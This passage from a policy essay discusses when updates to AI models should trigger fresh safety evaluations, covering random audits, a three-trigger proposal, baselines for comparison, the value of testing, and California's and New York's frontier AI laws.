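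Unlike these triggers, random full audits don't depend on someone having foreseen which kinds of change matter. Suppose each release that sets off no other trigger has a one-in-five chance of a full audit. If a fault passes from each release to the next, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten such releases in a row will be audited. If the fault is confined to one release, the chance that the release will be audited is 20%.

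Audits are a slow way to check how often the other triggers miss a fault. After four clean audits of releases that set off no other trigger, the 95% upper bound on the share of such releases with a detectable fault is still 53%. Someone other than the developer should choose which releases to audit, and only after the developer has finished work on them. Otherwise the developer could take extra care with the ones it knows will be audited.

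### Three triggers for silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall combine several of these ideas in a proposal for models that people use through a developer's own service. They want to replace vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
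| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the standing instructions, filters, tools, routing between models or computing budget for answers | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The proposal's main strength is that it covers parts of the system outside the model's weights without requiring a full evaluation for every small adjustment. But the component trigger is too weak for some changes. Giving Model B the power to release payments would change one component, so the supplier would only have to disclose the change unless B's test results also changed. A new permission that can cause serious harm should require new tests as well as disclosure.

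Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open how to set them. They expect some developers to improve their results on the reference tests while the model changes in other ways. Changing the tests regularly, or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. They also expect developers to object to the extra cost, greater exposure to audits and reduced freedom to make quick changes. They reply that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have formal rules for changes, though they don't claim that AI poses the same risks.

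Outsiders could enforce these triggers only if they could detect the changes, but many developers' terms of service restrict testing for research or oversight. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose legal protection for people who do such testing in good faith. The proposal works less well for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can modify those without telling the original developer.

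### Comparing with the last fully examined model

A rule that triggers a fresh examination based on the size of a change must specify which earlier model to compare against. Comparing only against the most recent release lets small changes accumulate without triggering an examination. This happened with chains of medical devices, where regulators cleared each new device by comparing it with an earlier one.

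Suppose a developer requires a full examination whenever a model's score on a dangerous task is more than 5% higher than the baseline, and each of ten successive releases scores 2% higher than the one before. If the baseline is always the previous release, the rule never triggers an examination, even though the tenth model scores about 22% higher than the original (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

If the baseline is the last fully examined model, the third release is 6.1% above it and triggers a full examination. If that model passes, it becomes the new baseline, and the next examinations are at the sixth and ninth releases. The developer carries out three full examinations instead of the ten needed to test every release.

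Ferrario and Hatherley's update notices always compare a system with its original version, so they may eventually appear after every update. Moving the baseline after each full examination solves this problem. The total change since the baseline is also easier to measure than the change from any single update, provided the developer can still run the baseline model.

The EU Code appears to prevent long chains of comparisons, but only by implication. Apart from models that predate the chapter, a model can be a reference only if its developer has completed the full assessment. Appendix 2 also describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. Together, these would mean that a model approved by comparison can't be the reference for the next one. But a developer could argue that the exemptions are part of the full process, so a model that used them has completed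 it. One sentence ruling out references that were themselves approved by comparison would remove the ambiguity.

The start of the chain has a clearer gap. Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment, so a developer could compare a new model with one that nobody had examined to the Code's standard. This matters little for flagship models, which have become far more capable since then, but a small, cheap model could still qualify. A review of the chapter could close both gaps. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years.

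The developer also needs a risk limit that doesn't depend on earlier models, because even a good baseline won't help if the developer accepts slightly more risk at each full examination. For the main systemic risks, the Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of capability and explain how they use them to decide what is acceptable. But developers can revise these tiers, as Anthropic did with its threshold for biological weapons, so outsiders need to watch for changes in the limit as well as in the model.

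### How much is a test worth?

Weighing the cost of a test against the harm it would prevent also shows how much a developer should be willing to pay for it. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of a fault that would cost $100 million, and a test would catch half of such faults in time. The average loss prevented is

0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million = $500,000,

so the test is worth up to $500,000. A second test that catches half of the faults missed by the first is worth up to $250,000. If it catches only the same faults as the first, it is worth nothing, however good it looks on its own.

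False alarms also reduce a test's value. If the first test wrongly flags 5% of sound releases and each unnecessary delay costs $2 million, false alarms cost an average of about $99,000 per release. The most the developer should pay for the test then falls to about $401,000.

The 1% is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, the test is worth between $5,000 and $2.5 million before counting false alarms, a range too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

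A test that costs $200,000 and catches half of these faults is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.4%, so the developer should run the test unless it has good evidence that the chance is lower. By the rule of three, it would take about 750 fault-free releases to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.4%, and no developer has a record nearly that long. The developer would therefore need evidence about the particular change, for example that it affected only a filter that rejects requests and can't make the model do anything new.

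Averages are a poor guide to irreversible harm, because they are useful only to someone who survives the bad outcomes. Suppose each of 50 releases has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Running a test on every release that catches half of the dangerous faults would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Each test may have been well worth running, but a 22% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. For harm of this kind, people should first set a limit on the total risk and then work out how much testing would keep the developer below it. If no available test can do that, the developer should delay the release or remove the dangerous ability.

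The people who pay for a test may also not be the people it protects. A company with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, even if its model does $100 million of damage to others. If it considers only its own losses, it will value the first test at $250,000, half of what the test is worth to everyone combined. This is a good reason not to let developers alone choose the triggers.

### Full testing of every release, or lighter reviews?

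The case for testing every release in full is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to make only a subtle difference, but had to withdraw it within days. Exempting minor releases also gives developers a reason to call a release minor.

Supporters of lighter, periodic reviews have a good argument that fully testing every release takes too long. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most systemic risks and test methods. A developer that releases a model every six weeks has 30 working days per release, so full testing would take up two-thirds of every cycle. The developer would probably rush the tests, and Anthropic found that rushing had made its own evaluations worse. The Code reflects part of this argument, since developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

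A mixed system would run quick tests on every release and full tests only on releases that meet a trigger. Suppose a full test costs $2 million and catches 80% of serious faults, while a quick test costs $100,000 and catches 30%. Over 20 releases, running the full test every time would cost $40 million. Running quick tests on all 20 and full tests on the five that meet a trigger would cost $12 million.

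If 90% of the faults are in those five releases, the mixed system catches 75% of all faults, almost as many as full testing does. If the triggers are no better than chance at picking out faulty releases, it catches only about 43%. The dispute depends largely on how well triggers predict faults, and nobody has good data on this. Random audits would provide some, so developers that want to test less should be willing to pay for them.

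The mixed system is the better choice for most updates, but the case for it is weak when a model is clearly more capable than any the developer has fully examined, or gains powers that could cause irreversible harm. Those releases need full tests even if every quick result is reassuring. If there isn't enough time to run them, the developer can release fewer models.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a fair objection to writing a particular test or amount of compute into law, but a weaker one to requiring developers to choose, publish and follow their own triggers.

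### What California and New York require for modified models

American states have mostly chosen transparency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act omits some stricter requirements of an earlier California bill, including annual third-party audits.

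New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it counts fine-tuning and other later modifications towards that total.

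Under the New York act, every report on a new or substantially modified model must give basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

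The New York act requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report, but it doesn't fix how large a modification has to be. The summaries cover whatever assessments the developer's framework calls for, and the act doesn't prescribe particular tests. If a developer decides that an update isn't substantial, it doesn't have to publish a new report, and outsiders may never learn that it made a decision they could question.

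In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If it commits to a full evaluation after every doubling of compute, the state can hold it to that promise. This makes voluntary triggers much more valuable to the public, but it also rewards developers for writing vague ones, because a company that promises to retest after "significant" changes is harder to penalise than one that names a number.

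Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and Congress could still replace all three laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The invoice company would learn little about payments from any of these state reports, because wrong payments fall far below the level of a catastrophe. The company would do better to put triggers in its contract. The supplier could agree to give notice before it changes the model's weights, filters or permissions, and to limit Model B to Model A's powers until B passes tests on changes to bank details.
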